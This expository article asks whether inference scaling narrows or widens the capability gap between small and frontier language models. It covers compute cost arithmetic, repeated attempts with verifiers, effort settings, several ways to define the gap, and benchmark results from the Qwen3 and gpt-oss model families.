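# Whether inference scaling narrows or widens the gap between small and frontier models

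## How models trade computation for better answers

Inference scaling, which researchers also call test-time compute, means using more computation when running a trained language model on a task to get a better result. The extra computation can go into longer reasoning, repeated attempts, a search through possible steps, or a long run in which the model uses tools. The older way to improve results is to train a larger model on more data. The developer pays for that training once, before release, whereas whoever uses the model pays for inference scaling on every task.

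Anyone with enough time and hardware can use more computation to get better answers, even with only a small model. A small model here means one with far fewer parameters than the frontier models, the most capable available at the time. If small models can make up for their size by working longer, strong capabilities will spread quickly to cheap hardware. But small models will fall further behind if the extra computation mostly helps models that are already strong. The outcome may also vary by type of task.

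### What a token costs

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It chooses each token by doing arithmetic with its parameters, the numbers its developer set through training. A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parts, so only a small fraction of its parameters are active at a time, according to the research group Epoch AI. The number of active parameters largely determines how much computation each token requires.

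The arithmetic is simple. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), each active parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives a rule of thumb for a whole answer:

computation ≈ 2 × active parameters × generated tokens

The unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) applies the rule of about two operations per active parameter per token to two of the company's models. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active, and Inkling-Small has 276 billion, of which 12 billion are active. An answer of 10,000 tokens, including reasoning, therefore takes about 820 trillion operations on Inkling and 240 trillion on Inkling-Small. With the same computation, Inkling-Small can write about 3.4 times as many tokens.

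The rule leaves out attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. With full attention, the computation needed to process a text grows with the square of its length. Epoch AI measured this effect through the delay before the first word of an answer. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, another 10,000 tokens of input added 0.07 seconds when the input was 100,000 tokens long and 0.22 seconds when it was a million. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, they added 0.13 seconds at both lengths, probably because Anthropic chose a different design. Many open model families have also moved to kinds of attention that need less computation, so how much more very long reasoning requires now depends considerably on the model.

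Speed also depends on memory, because a chip has to read a model's parameters before it can calculate with them. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) treats the time per token as whichever takes longer, the reading or the arithmetic. When a machine serves one person, reading takes longer, so most of the arithmetic capacity sits idle. Serving many people at once uses more of that capacity, because the machine can read the parameters once for all of them. Epoch AI calculated that the output of a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters, keeps rising until about 870 people use it at the same time. Someone who runs a model alone can't share the reading in this way, even if the model is small.

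For these reasons, prices follow the rule only loosely. Llama 3 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, and both are dense. Yet in the 2024 figures that Erdil cites for the fastest service on ordinary Nvidia chips, the larger model cost only four and a half times as much, at 90 cents per million tokens compared with 20 cents.

### Ways to spend more on a task

The most familiar method is longer reasoning, in which the model writes reasoning tokens, text that works through the problem, before it answers. Each token gets a fixed amount of computation, so writing more of them gives the model more computation and lets it build on intermediate results. Longer reasoning does not always help, though. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, on science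 questions and on AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. On the harder problems, Qwen3-32B was right in 45% of its longer pieces of reasoning and 22% of its shorter ones. DeepSeek-R1 did better with shorter reasoning, at 61% compared with 48% for longer. They attributed the difference to how the developers had trained the models.

A user can also run the model on the same question several times independently, say 64, and take the most common answer. This method needs no judge, but it works only when separate attempts can give identical answers, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Computation rises almost in proportion to the number of attempts, except that the formula used in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) counts the prompt only once. The wait need not rise much, because the attempts can run at the same time. Agarwal and colleagues therefore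 count total tokens to measure computation and sequential tokens to measure the shortest possible delay.

Voting fails when the right answer is rare, but a verifier can still find it. A verifier is anything that judges whether a candidate answer is right, such as a test suite, a proof checker or another model. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 5%, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. The user benefits only if the verifier picks out the right attempt, and small models do not always have a verifier that can do this.

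Selecting well among candidate answers can raise a model's score. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes a model that competed in that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system generated many candidate programs and used test cases and a learned scoring function to choose which 50 to submit. It scored 213 points, whereas choosing at random would have scored 156. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362 without any selection, above the gold medal threshold, with the contest's grader in effect serving as the verifier.

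Verifiers also use computation, and studies of small models can rely on a large verifier that is easy to overlook. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning*, a 2025 paper on mathematics in many languages, bases one of its compute estimates on a model of 1.5 billion parameters that writes the answers and a model of 72 billion that scores them. The larger model does 48 times as much arithmetic to read each token as the smaller one does to write it.

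A search program can score partial answers and continue only the promising ones. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial answers at each step, while tree search can also return to an earlier branching point. Agarwal and colleagues found that wider beams either left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. The drop was sharp for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B once the beam held more than two candidates. Their beam search kept the text that the model rated most probable, so the result is weak evidence about searches in which a separate verifier scores each step.

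The longest runs belong to agents. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe an agentic model as a language model plus a harness, a program that takes the model through repeated rounds of reasoning, acting and observing. The action might be a web search or a run of some code. Here extra spending buys more rounds, and each round can bring in something that no amount of private reasoning would supply, such as an error message. All these methods need a limit somewhere. The inference budget is that limit, whether in tokens, attempts, turns, time or money. (Test-time training, a rarer method, adjusts the parameters themselves on a task's examples before the model answers.)

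### How long reasoning became productive

Earlier models gave better answers when asked to reason step by step, but they had little training in how to use long reasoning well. Reinforcement learning provided that training. The model attempts many problems, a grader rewards the successful attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the kind of reasoning that led to success more likely.

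OpenAI announced o1, its first model of this type, on September 12, 2024. Its accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more computation per question. OpenAI reported that o1 had learned to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when one was failing. *o1: A Technical Primer*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, calls this implicit search because the backtracking happens inside the text that the model writes, with no separate program managing the alternatives. On the 2024 AIME exams, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 9% of the problems in a single attempt and o1 solved 74%. A vote among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and ranking 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%.

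Two years later, reasoning length is a standard product setting. OpenAI offers developers up to seven effort levels, from "none" to "max", depending on the model. A response may use anything from a few hundred reasoning tokens to tens of thousands, which the customer pays for as output. A separate "pro" mode does more work still. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* lists five levels and describes them as a signal to the model rather than a strict budget, since the model will still reason about a hard problem at a low setting. Anthropic recommends the second-highest level, "xhigh", for coding and agent work that runs for more than half an hour on budgets of millions of tokens. It also warns that Claude Fable 5.2 shows most of its gain by "high", and that "max" often adds only a little.

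The effort setting changes the cost of an answer considerably. The programmer Simon Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) lists the cost of each drawing. On GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's frontier model, the drawing cost 11.55 cents at high effort and 88.71 cents at max. At Astra's price of $40 per million output tokens, those costs correspond to roughly 2,900 and 22,000 tokens. On the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, the cost rose from 2.41 cents to 13.69, so Sol at its highest setting cost more than Astra at high.

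### Small, cheap and open-weight

Small models are not necessarily cheap or open-weight, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Size refers to parameters, but a model can be small by the number it computes with and large by the number it stores. Inkling-Small needs only as much arithmetic as a 12-billion-parameter model, but its owner has to store all 276 billion parameters. At half a byte each, a common compressed format, they fill 138 gigabytes, several times the memory of a consumer graphics card.

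A low price per token does not guarantee a low price per task. Sol's output tokens cost a quarter as much as Astra's, but a user who needs four times as many of them saves nothing. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) also accounts for failures by dividing the average cost of an answer by the share of answers that are correct.

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, but such a model can be very large. Kimi K2.6, which Epoch AI ranked as the most capable open model in May 2026, has a trillion parameters, and few individuals own a machine that could run it well. Anthropic sells Claude Haiku 5.5 for fast, high-volume work, which suggests that the model is small, though Anthropic has not published its size. Customers can choose among all five effort levels, so evidence about Haiku may show what small models can do with more inference. However, the model is closed,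 so nobody can download it and remove its safeguards.

Small models also improve through distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes the standard case, in which a frontier model's written reasoning becomes training material for cheaper models. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling-Small partly in this way, with Inkling as the teacher. Inkling-Small scored 31.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions across many fields, against 29.7% for Inkling, and it stayed ahead at every effort setting. Inkling kept its lead in factual knowledge, and it scored 23.7% on an agent test called τ³-Banking, against 15.5% for Inkling-Small. Inkling-Small also had a later start, a revised mix of training data and two extra weeks of reinforcement learning on coding, so its higher exam score is mainly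 due to training rather than longer reasoning.

### Substitute or multiplier

One view is that extra inference substitutes for size. A model with a tenth of the active parameters can write ten times as much for the same computation, and many problems are hard because they have many steps, each of which a small model can do. If the model can also notice when a check fails and try again, repeated attempts will make up for its smaller size. When a test suite or proof checker can detect failures, even a one-in-twenty chance of success per attempt is enough. Distillation also continues to transfer the reasoning habits of frontier models to smaller ones. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Snell and others in which adjusting the computation to the difficulty of each question worked better than enlarging the model.

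The opposing view is that extra inference multiplies ability a model already has. Fifty attempts with a 5% chance each will usually produce a success, but more attempts don't help a model that has no chance of solving the problem, and longer reasoning from a false premise only extends the mistake. In OpenAI's 2024 figures for AIME, voting among 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's score from 9.3% to 13.4% and the much stronger o1-preview's from 44.6% to 56.7%. Frontier models can use extra inference too, and they start from a higher point. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 at its lower effort settings often outperforms earlier models at "xhigh". On this view, the strongest models gain the most if everyone uses more inference.

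## Which gap is meant, and how to measure it

These two views can both draw support from the same results, because people who ask whether a gap is closing may have different gaps in mind. Five are in use:

- the score gap at equal use, which is the difference in percentage points when both models get the same number of tokens or attempts
- the score gap at equal cost, which is the difference when both get the same computation or money
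- the budget multiplier, which is how many times more the weaker model must spend to match the stronger model's success rate
- the ceiling gap, which is the difference between the success rates that the models approach as their budgets grow without limit
- the lag, which is the time between a frontier model reaching a level and an open-weight model reaching it

Which gap matters depends on the decision. A company looking for the cheapest way to process a million documents needs to know the gap at equal cost. A government assessing whether a downloadable model could ever carry out a dangerous task needs to know the model's ceiling, because a determined user may spend far more than an ordinary customer.

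### One pair of models, several answers

Suppose a small model has a 2% chance of solving each task in one attempt and a large model has a 30% chance. Suppose also that attempts are independent and the verifier is perfect, though real verifiers often are not. A model with a chance *p* of solving a task in one attempt then has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* chance of solving it within *N* attempts. The table also includes a second small model, which has a 4% chance per attempt on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest.

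| Attempts per task | Large model | Small model | Gap in points | Small model with no chance on half the tasks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 2.0% | 28.0 | 2.0% | 28.0 |
| 10 | 97.2% | 18.3% | 78.9 | 16.8% | 80.4 |
| 100 | 100.0% | 86.7% | 13.3 | 49.2% | 50.8 |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 | 50.0% | 50.0 |

For the ordinary small model, the gap is 28 points with one attempt, 79 with ten and 13 with a hundred. Researchers could therefore accurately report that extra inference widened or narrowed the gap, depending on whether they compared one attempt with ten or ten with a hundred.

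The budget multiplier does not change with the number of attempts. The small model's *n* attempts match the large model's *N* attempts when 0.98^*n* = 0.7^*N*. Taking logarithms gives *n*/*N* = ln 0.7 / ln 0.98, or about 17.7, for any *N*. So the small model needs about 18 attempts to match one by the large model, and about 177 to match ten.

Whether that is worth doing depends on the price. If an attempt by the small model costs a twentieth as much, 17.7 attempts cost 88% as much as one large-model attempt, so the small model reaches the same success rate for less money. It can make 20 attempts for the price of one large-model attempt and succeeds 33% of the time, compared with 30% for the large model. With twice that budget, it succeeds 55% of the time, compared with 51%. The small model is ahead whenever the two models spend the same amount of money, even though it is behind whenever they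 make the same number of attempts. If its attempts cost a tenth as much instead of a twentieth, the large model would be cheaper.

The second small model has the same single-attempt score as the ordinary one and is less than two points behind it after ten attempts. After a hundred attempts it is 37 points behind, and it can never pass 50%. It needs about 22 attempts to match one by the large model, but no number of attempts will match two, which succeed 51% of the time. For any target above 50%, the budget multiplier is infinite, so a lower price doesn't help.

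### Equal tokens or equal computation

Model rankings also change with the token budget. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) tested four open-weight models of 8 to 70 billion parameters with limits of 64 to 4,096 tokens per question. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B led at 256 tokens with 62.4%, while GPT-OSS 20B scored 48.6%. At 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B led with 94.9%.

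At equal tokens, however, the two models used different amounts of computation. GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model with 3.6 billion active parameters, while Llama 3.3 70B is dense. By the rule of two operations per active parameter per token, generating 4,096 tokens with GPT-OSS takes about 29 trillion operations, and generating 256 with Llama takes about 36 trillion. In the same experiment, the smaller model was 14 points behind at equal tokens but 32 points ahead with slightly less computation. The models differ in training as well as size, since only GPT-OSS was trained for long reasoning.

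A token limit also favors models that give shorter answers. Guedes de Souza and Panisson counted an answer as wrong if the model ran out of tokens before finishing it. Even at 4,096 tokens, Qwen-3 32B ran out on 59.7% of the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, whereas Llama 3.3 70B did so on only 0.5%. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, GPT-OSS 20B had the best score at the highest limit, but Qwen led on the problems that all four models had finished. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, came first on GPQA-Diamond at 512 tokens with 21.2%. Guessing among four choices would score about 25%, so that lead probably reflects finishing in time more than knowledge of science.

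*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 3 8B with Llama 3 70B at equal computation by letting the smaller model make more attempts. Which model did better depended on the kind of task. The 8B model solved more problems at least once on GSM8K, on the harder MATH set and on MiniF2F, where the models write formal proofs. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the 70B model was almost always the better choice.

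Brown and colleagues also compared costs in dollars, at 2024 prices, on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark in which models try to fix reported bugs in real software. Five attempts per bug with the open-weight DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. The price of reaching a given capability falls quickly, as Epoch AI points out, so a gap measured in dollars needs to be reported with the date of the prices.

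### Multipliers and ceilings in real data

In the worked example, the multiplier was constant because every task was equally hard. Brown and colleagues found something close to a constant multiplier in real models. They ran models up to 10,000 times on each problem and plotted the share of problems solved at least once against the number of attempts, on a logarithmic axis. Within a model family, the curves had much the same S shape, but the weaker models' curves lay further to the right. Because the axis is logarithmic, a fixed horizontal distance between curves means a fixed ratio between budgets.

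In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) grouped models by the computation used to train them and estimated how many times more tokens the models trained with less computation need to reach the same score. To reach 70% on GPQA-Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. The ratio is about 14, although the article puts it at 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25. The estimate is rough because each group pools different models. It also counts tokens rather than cost, and models trained with less computation tend to be smaller, so their tokens are usually cheaper.

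Real benchmarks mix easy and hard problems, which slows the gains from repeated attempts. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) therefore applies the formula to each problem separately and then averages the results. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that using the average success rate instead always overstates the gain when difficulty varies. For example, in Brown and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of SWE-bench Lite with one attempt and 56% with 250. If each attempt had had a 15.9% chance of success on every problem, 20 attempts would have solved 97%.

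The shape of the curve depends on the hardest problems. On any one problem, each further attempt reduces the chance that all attempts fail by the same factor. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derives that failure across a whole benchmark falls much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, if enough problems have success rates close to zero. In *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, the typical exponent for small models on MATH is about 0.35, so halving the remaining failures takes about seven times as many attempts. If two models have the same exponent and the same ceiling, the multiplier between them settles at a constant. If the small model's exponent is lower, the multiplier keeps growing with the budget.

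Ceilings are harder to measure. Bay and Yearick show that with a perfect verifier the success rate approaches 100% minus the share of problems on which the model has no chance. But Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every possible text some probability will eventually write the right answer. In practice, then, a ceiling is the level beyond which improvement would take more attempts than anyone could run. Brown and colleagues tested eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and none solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts at each. Gemma-2B's success rate rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. Failing a problem 10,000 times is compatible with a chance of success of up to about 3 in 10,000 per attempt, so this experiment can't separate very hard problems from impossible ones.

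Researchers can also estimate a ceiling by fitting a formula to the curve, but the result depends on the formula. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* fits two formulas to the same MATH results for Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 3 8B. The ceilings range from 80% to 95% with the formula in which attempts are correlated, and from 93% to 100% with the one in which problems differ in difficulty.

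A more practical approach is to count the tasks that a model solves more than once. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) treat a task as within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two separate runs, so that one lucky success doesn't count. The team, led from the UK AI Security Institute, gave six frontier models up to 10 million tokens per run on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. All six were still improving at that limit, so these scores were not the highest they could reach. The team recommends comparing models at the same token budgets, across a wide range, because results at a single budget can't show whether a model has stopped improving.

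### Levels and dates

The lag measures the gap between models in time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) takes an open model's score and finds the earliest date on which any closed model had reached it. In June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index of capability, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model in June, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. In May, Epoch AI reported an average gap of four months, or 8 points on its own index. If frontier models began to improve twice as fast and the lag stayed at four months, the gap in points would double.

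A lag also depends on the budget. Suppose the large model in the worked example came out in January and the ordinary small model, which has open weights, came out in May. If both get one attempt per task, the small model has not caught up by May and the lag is still growing. If the small model gets 18 attempts per task, it catches up on release and the lag is four months.

### Scores near 100% and logarithmic axes

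A gap measured in points has to close as the stronger model approaches 100%. After ten attempts, the large model in the example can gain only another 2.8 points, so almost any further progress by the small model narrows the gap. But the ratio of their failure rates grows. The small model fails 29 times as often as the large one at ten attempts, and hundreds of trillions of times as often at a hundred.

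The real limit can be a little below 100%. Brown and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B on 128 GSM8K problems, and the only one it failed to solve in 10,000 attempts had a wrong answer in the answer key.

A benchmark close to its limit also gives little information about which model is better. The saturation index in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) rises as the differences between the top models shrink to the size of the measurement error. Statistical methods can recover some of the lost detail. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), models with safety scores of 0.957 and 0.999 could still be nearly five standard units apart on an estimated scale of ability. But this works only while the models still get some items wrong. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) simulates a test that became so easy that a quarter of the test-takers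 answered everything correctly. Among the top fifth, the rank correlation between estimated and true ability fell from 0.55 to 0.28, and changing the scale did not restore it, because test-takers with identical answers get identical estimates. For comparing small and frontier models, harder tasks and budget multipliers measured at scores well below 100% are better than statistical corrections.

A curve can also flatten because the model has run out of ability or because it has little left to gain. When McFadyen and colleagues tested models on a simulated 32-step cyberattack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much newer Mythos Preview both stopped improving within the limit of 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had probably run out of ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

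Charts of inference scaling usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal step multiplies the budget, often by ten. *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) explains that a straight line on such a chart means each further gain of the same size costs several times as much as the last, even though the line looks like steady progress. The axis also makes budget multipliers look small. On a chart running from one attempt to 10,000, a multiplier of 18 takes up less than a third of the width, and it looks the same whether it separates 10 cents from $1.80 or $1,000 from $18,000.

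Slopes on these charts can mislead as well. In the worked example, going from one attempt to ten adds 67 points for the large model and 16 for the ordinary small one, while going from ten to a hundred adds 3 points for the large model and 68 for the small one. Both models follow exactly the same curve, with the small model further back on it, so these differences don't show that the large model makes better use of extra inference at first and the small one later. Forethought treats a shift of the curve to the left as a constant saving in cost, and a steeper slope or a higher plateau as more substantial progress. These changes are visible only if the two curves cover some of the same budgets. OpenAI's chart for the ARC-AGI puzzles showed no o1 and o3 results at the same cost, and the most expensive version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much computation as the cheapest version of o1.

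### Larger tasks need more tokens

Models also use more tokens on larger tasks. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, Greenblatt (2026) uses "inference scaling" only for spending more on a task of the same size. Greenblatt measures this by the model's cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task. If a model costs $1 to run on a task worth $100 of human work and $10 on a task worth $1,000, the fraction is 1% both times. Spending $10 on the $100 task raises the fraction to 10%, which counts as inference scaling.

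Greenblatt expects a model's costs to rise roughly in proportion to task length at first, as a person's do. Past some length, each further increase takes disproportionately more computation. Better models reach that point at longer task lengths. Greenblatt illustrates this with curves drawn from invented data, so their shape is a hypothesis. In one example, a domain with easily checked answers, doubling the length of task a model can complete might take eight times the computation.

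If a small model were already in that range while a frontier model's computation still rose in proportion to task length, the budget multiplier would grow quickly. Going from one-hour to eight-hour tasks is three doublings, so the frontier model would need 8 times as much computation and the small model 512 times as much, making the multiplier 64 times larger. A multiplier measured on short questions may therefore be far too low for long projects.

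Toby Ord (2025), in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, found a similar flattening in data from METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, and about $120 on two-hour tasks, as much as the human engineers cost. These hourly figures are probably too high, because Ord divides the spending limit by the task length and many runs cost less than the limit. METR had also estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from those of the older o1. Ord concludes that part of the progress at the frontier comes from spending that can't keep growing, whereas Greenblatt thinks most of the recent progress does not. They disagree about how costs change from one frontier model to the next, but both describe a single model's returns as diminishing on longer tasks.

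A frontier model may have a larger total bill because it completed long tasks that the small model could not do at any price, which is a difference in ceilings. A fixed token limit can also make a model's ceiling on long tasks look lower than it is, as it did for Qwen's unfinished answers. A million tokens may be enough for an hour's work but not a week's, so failures are weak evidence about the model unless the token budget grows with the task.

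## What extra reasoning buys at different model sizes

Comparing models from the same family is the fairest way to test how size affects how much a model gains from extra reasoning, because one developer built them with similar data and methods. Comparing a small model from one company with a large model from another mixes the effect of size with the effects of everything else the companies did differently. Even models in the same family differ in more than size, since developers often train the smaller ones partly on the output of the larger ones.

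### Reasoning on and off in the Qwen3 family

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) covers the widest range of sizes, with eight open-weight models from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. Each can answer with or without generating reasoning tokens first. Without them, a model can still write out some steps in its answer, so the comparison is between long and short reasoning. The Qwen Team allowed up to 38,912 tokens per answer on AIME and 32,768 on the other tests.

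| Qwen3 model | AIME 2025, off | AIME 2025, on | GPQA-Diamond, off | GPQA-Diamond, on | MATH-500, off | MATH-500, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.6% | 15.1% | 22.9% | 27.9% | 55.2% | 77.6% |
| 1.7B | 9.8% | 36.8% | 28.6% | 40.1% | 73.0% | 93.4% |
| 4B | 19.1% | 65.6% | 41.7% | 55.9% | 84.8% | 97.0% |
| 8B | 20.9% | 67.3% | 39.3% | 62.0% | 87.4% | 97.4% |
| 14B | 23.3% | 70.4% | 54.8% | 64.0% | 90.0% | 96.8% |
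| 30B (3B active) | 21.6% | 70.9% | 54.8% | 65.8% | 89.8% | 98.0% |
| 32B | 20.2% | 72.9% | 54.6% | 68.4% | 88.6% | 97.2% |
| 235B (22B active) | 24.7% | 81.5% | 62.9% | 71.1% | 91.2% | 98.0% |

Reasoning widens the gap between the 4B and 235B models on AIME 2025 from 5.6 points to 15.9. It narrows the gap on MATH-500 from 6.4 points to 1.0, and on GPQA-Diamond from 21.2 to 15.2. The models nearly tie on MATH-500 partly because the test has too few hard questions to separate them, but that can't explain the narrowing on GPQA-Diamond, where the best score is 71%.

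Very small models gain much less from reasoning on the contest problems. On AIME 2025, the 0.6B model gains 12.5 points, the 1.7B model 27.0 and the 4B model 46.5. Above 4B the gain grows slowly, reaching 56.8 points for the largest model, at 235B. Comparing only the 0.6B and 235B models would show the gap tripling, from 22 points to 66.

Reasoning can also outweigh size, depending on the subject. On AIME 2025, the 4B model with reasoning scores 65.6%, compared with 24.7% for the 235B model without it. On GPQA-Diamond, which needs more scientific knowledge, the 4B model with reasoning scores seven points lower than the 235B model without it.

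Turning reasoning on or off gives only two points on the curve of score against reasoning length. To get more, the Qwen Team stopped the model's reasoning at a chosen length and inserted an instruction to answer from its reasoning so far. Scores on four tests of mathematics, science and coding rose smoothly as the limit increased, and the team expected further gains beyond 32,000 tokens. But the team published these curves only for the 235B model, so they don't show whether smaller models' scores level off sooner.

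### Effort levels in the gpt-oss pair

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives scores for two open-weight models at three effort settings. The models have 116.8 billion and 20.9 billion total parameters, but their active parameters are much closer, at 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion, so the smaller model needs about 70% as much arithmetic per token. Comparing them therefore mostly shows the effect of storing more parameters and training for longer. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of Nvidia H100 time to train the larger model and just over a tenth of that for the smaller one.

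| Test | 20B at low, medium, high | 120B at low, medium, high | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 37.1%, 72.1%, 91.7% | 50.4%, 80.0%, 92.5% | 13.3, 7.9, 0.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 56.8%, 66.0%, 71.5% | 67.1%, 73.1%, 80.1% | 10.3, 7.1, 8.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4.2%, 7.0%, 10.9% | 5.2%, 8.6%, 14.9% | 1.0, 1.6, 4.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 6.3%, 8.8%, 17.3% | 9.1%, 11.3%, 19.0% | 2.8, 2.5, 1.7 |
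| HealthBench | 40.4%, 41.8%, 42.5% | 53.0%, 55.9%, 57.6% | 12.6, 14.1, 15.1 |

Without tools, the gap between the two models almost disappears on AIME 2025, where both end above 90%. It quadruples on Humanity's Last Exam, where neither reaches 15%. On GPQA-Diamond, which is between the two in difficulty, the gap shows no steady trend. These results fit the idea that gaps narrow on nearly saturated tests and widen on the hardest ones.

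Some of that pattern comes from measuring the gap in points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger model scored 1.24 times as high as the smaller one at low effort and 1.37 times as high at high effort. If the ratio had stayed at 1.24, the gap would still have grown to 2.6 points because both scores rose. So more than half of the four-point gap at high effort reflects proportional growth, and the rest comes from the 120B model's larger relative gain.

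The near-tie on AIME is also uncertain. On the 2025 exams, the smaller model failed 1.27 times as often as the larger one at low effort and 1.11 times as often at high effort, so it caught up by that measure too. But on the 2024 exams, the ratio grew from 1.32 to 1.88, even though the gap in points fell from 14.2 to 3.7. Each year has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points. The two models perform similarly on this contest at high effort, but we can't tell from these data which would do better on a harder contest of the same kind.

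OpenAI attributes the models' strength in mathematics to their effective use of very long reasoning. The 20B model averages over 20,000 tokens per AIME problem. OpenAI attributes this model's weaker GPQA score to its smaller size, because GPQA depends more on knowledge. Results on HealthBench, which uses realistic health conversations, fit this explanation. The smaller model scored only 2.1 points higher at high effort than at low effort, and its high-effort score was still more than 10 points below the larger model's low-effort score.

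Tools may make up for some missing knowledge. OpenAI trained both models to search the web and run Python code. With tools, the gap on Humanity's Last Exam shrank from 2.8 points to 1.7 as reasoning effort rose. On GPQA-Diamond at high effort, the gap was 6.7 points with tools and 8.6 without. These differences are small, but they suggest that a small model gains more from long reasoning when it can look things up.

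Comparing the two models at different effort settings may be more useful to someone choosing between them. The 20B model at high effort beats the 120B model at medium effort on AIME 2025 (91.7% to 80.0%) and Humanity's Last Exam (10.9% to 8.6%), and falls just short on GPQA-Diamond (71.5% to 73.1%). In these cases, one more step of effort raises scores about as much as the extra 96 billion parameters do, or more. But running the 120B model at high effort too gives it a clear lead on the two harder tests, GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam.

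### Why the direction depends on the questions

*TO THINK OR NOT TO THINK* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for these differences. The researchers asked three Qwen3 models (1.7B, 4B and 8B) the same mathematics questions many times. For each model, they sorted the questions by how often it answered correctly, then compared its longer and shorter answers to each question.

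Reasoning length mattered mainly on questions that a model answered correctly between 25% and 75% of the time. Accuracy on these questions was highest near the average length of the model's correct answers, and lower when the reasoning was shorter or longer. Length made little difference on questions the model nearly always got right, or on the hardest questions, which it seldom solved at any length.

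Which questions fall in the middle group depends on the model. On an easy test, a large model already solves most questions, while a small one still has many in the middle group, so extra reasoning mostly helps the small one. On a hard test, the large model has more questions in the middle group, and the small one fails most questions however long it reasons. Within the Qwen3 family, this would narrow the gap on MATH-500 and widen it on AIME 2025.

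The explanation probably holds only for moderate changes in length. He et al. compared answers that happened to be longer or shorter under the same settings, and did not test a token limit ten times as large. A question that a model almost never solves at one limit can become easy at a much larger one. For example, Qwen3.5-4B, a newer 4B model, solved 0.3% of AIME problems with a limit of about 4,000 tokens and 78.8% with 64,000.

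### Small models that stopped gaining

Word puzzles provide some of the most direct evidence that small models can't benefit from more reasoning tokens. In the New York Times Spelling Bee, players make as many words as they can from seven letters, one of which must appear in every word. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 58 of these puzzles to five Qwen3 models with limits of about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 reasoning tokens. As the limit rose, the 4B and 8B models stayed flat, the 14B model got worse, and only the 30B and 32B models improved.

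The detailed results are less favorable to large models than this summary. Tuck and Verma scored the answers from 0 to 1 using F1, which combines the share of a model's words that were correct with the share of all valid words that it found. Between the two lower limits, the 32B model improved by only 0.033, to 0.343, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.154 between puzzles.

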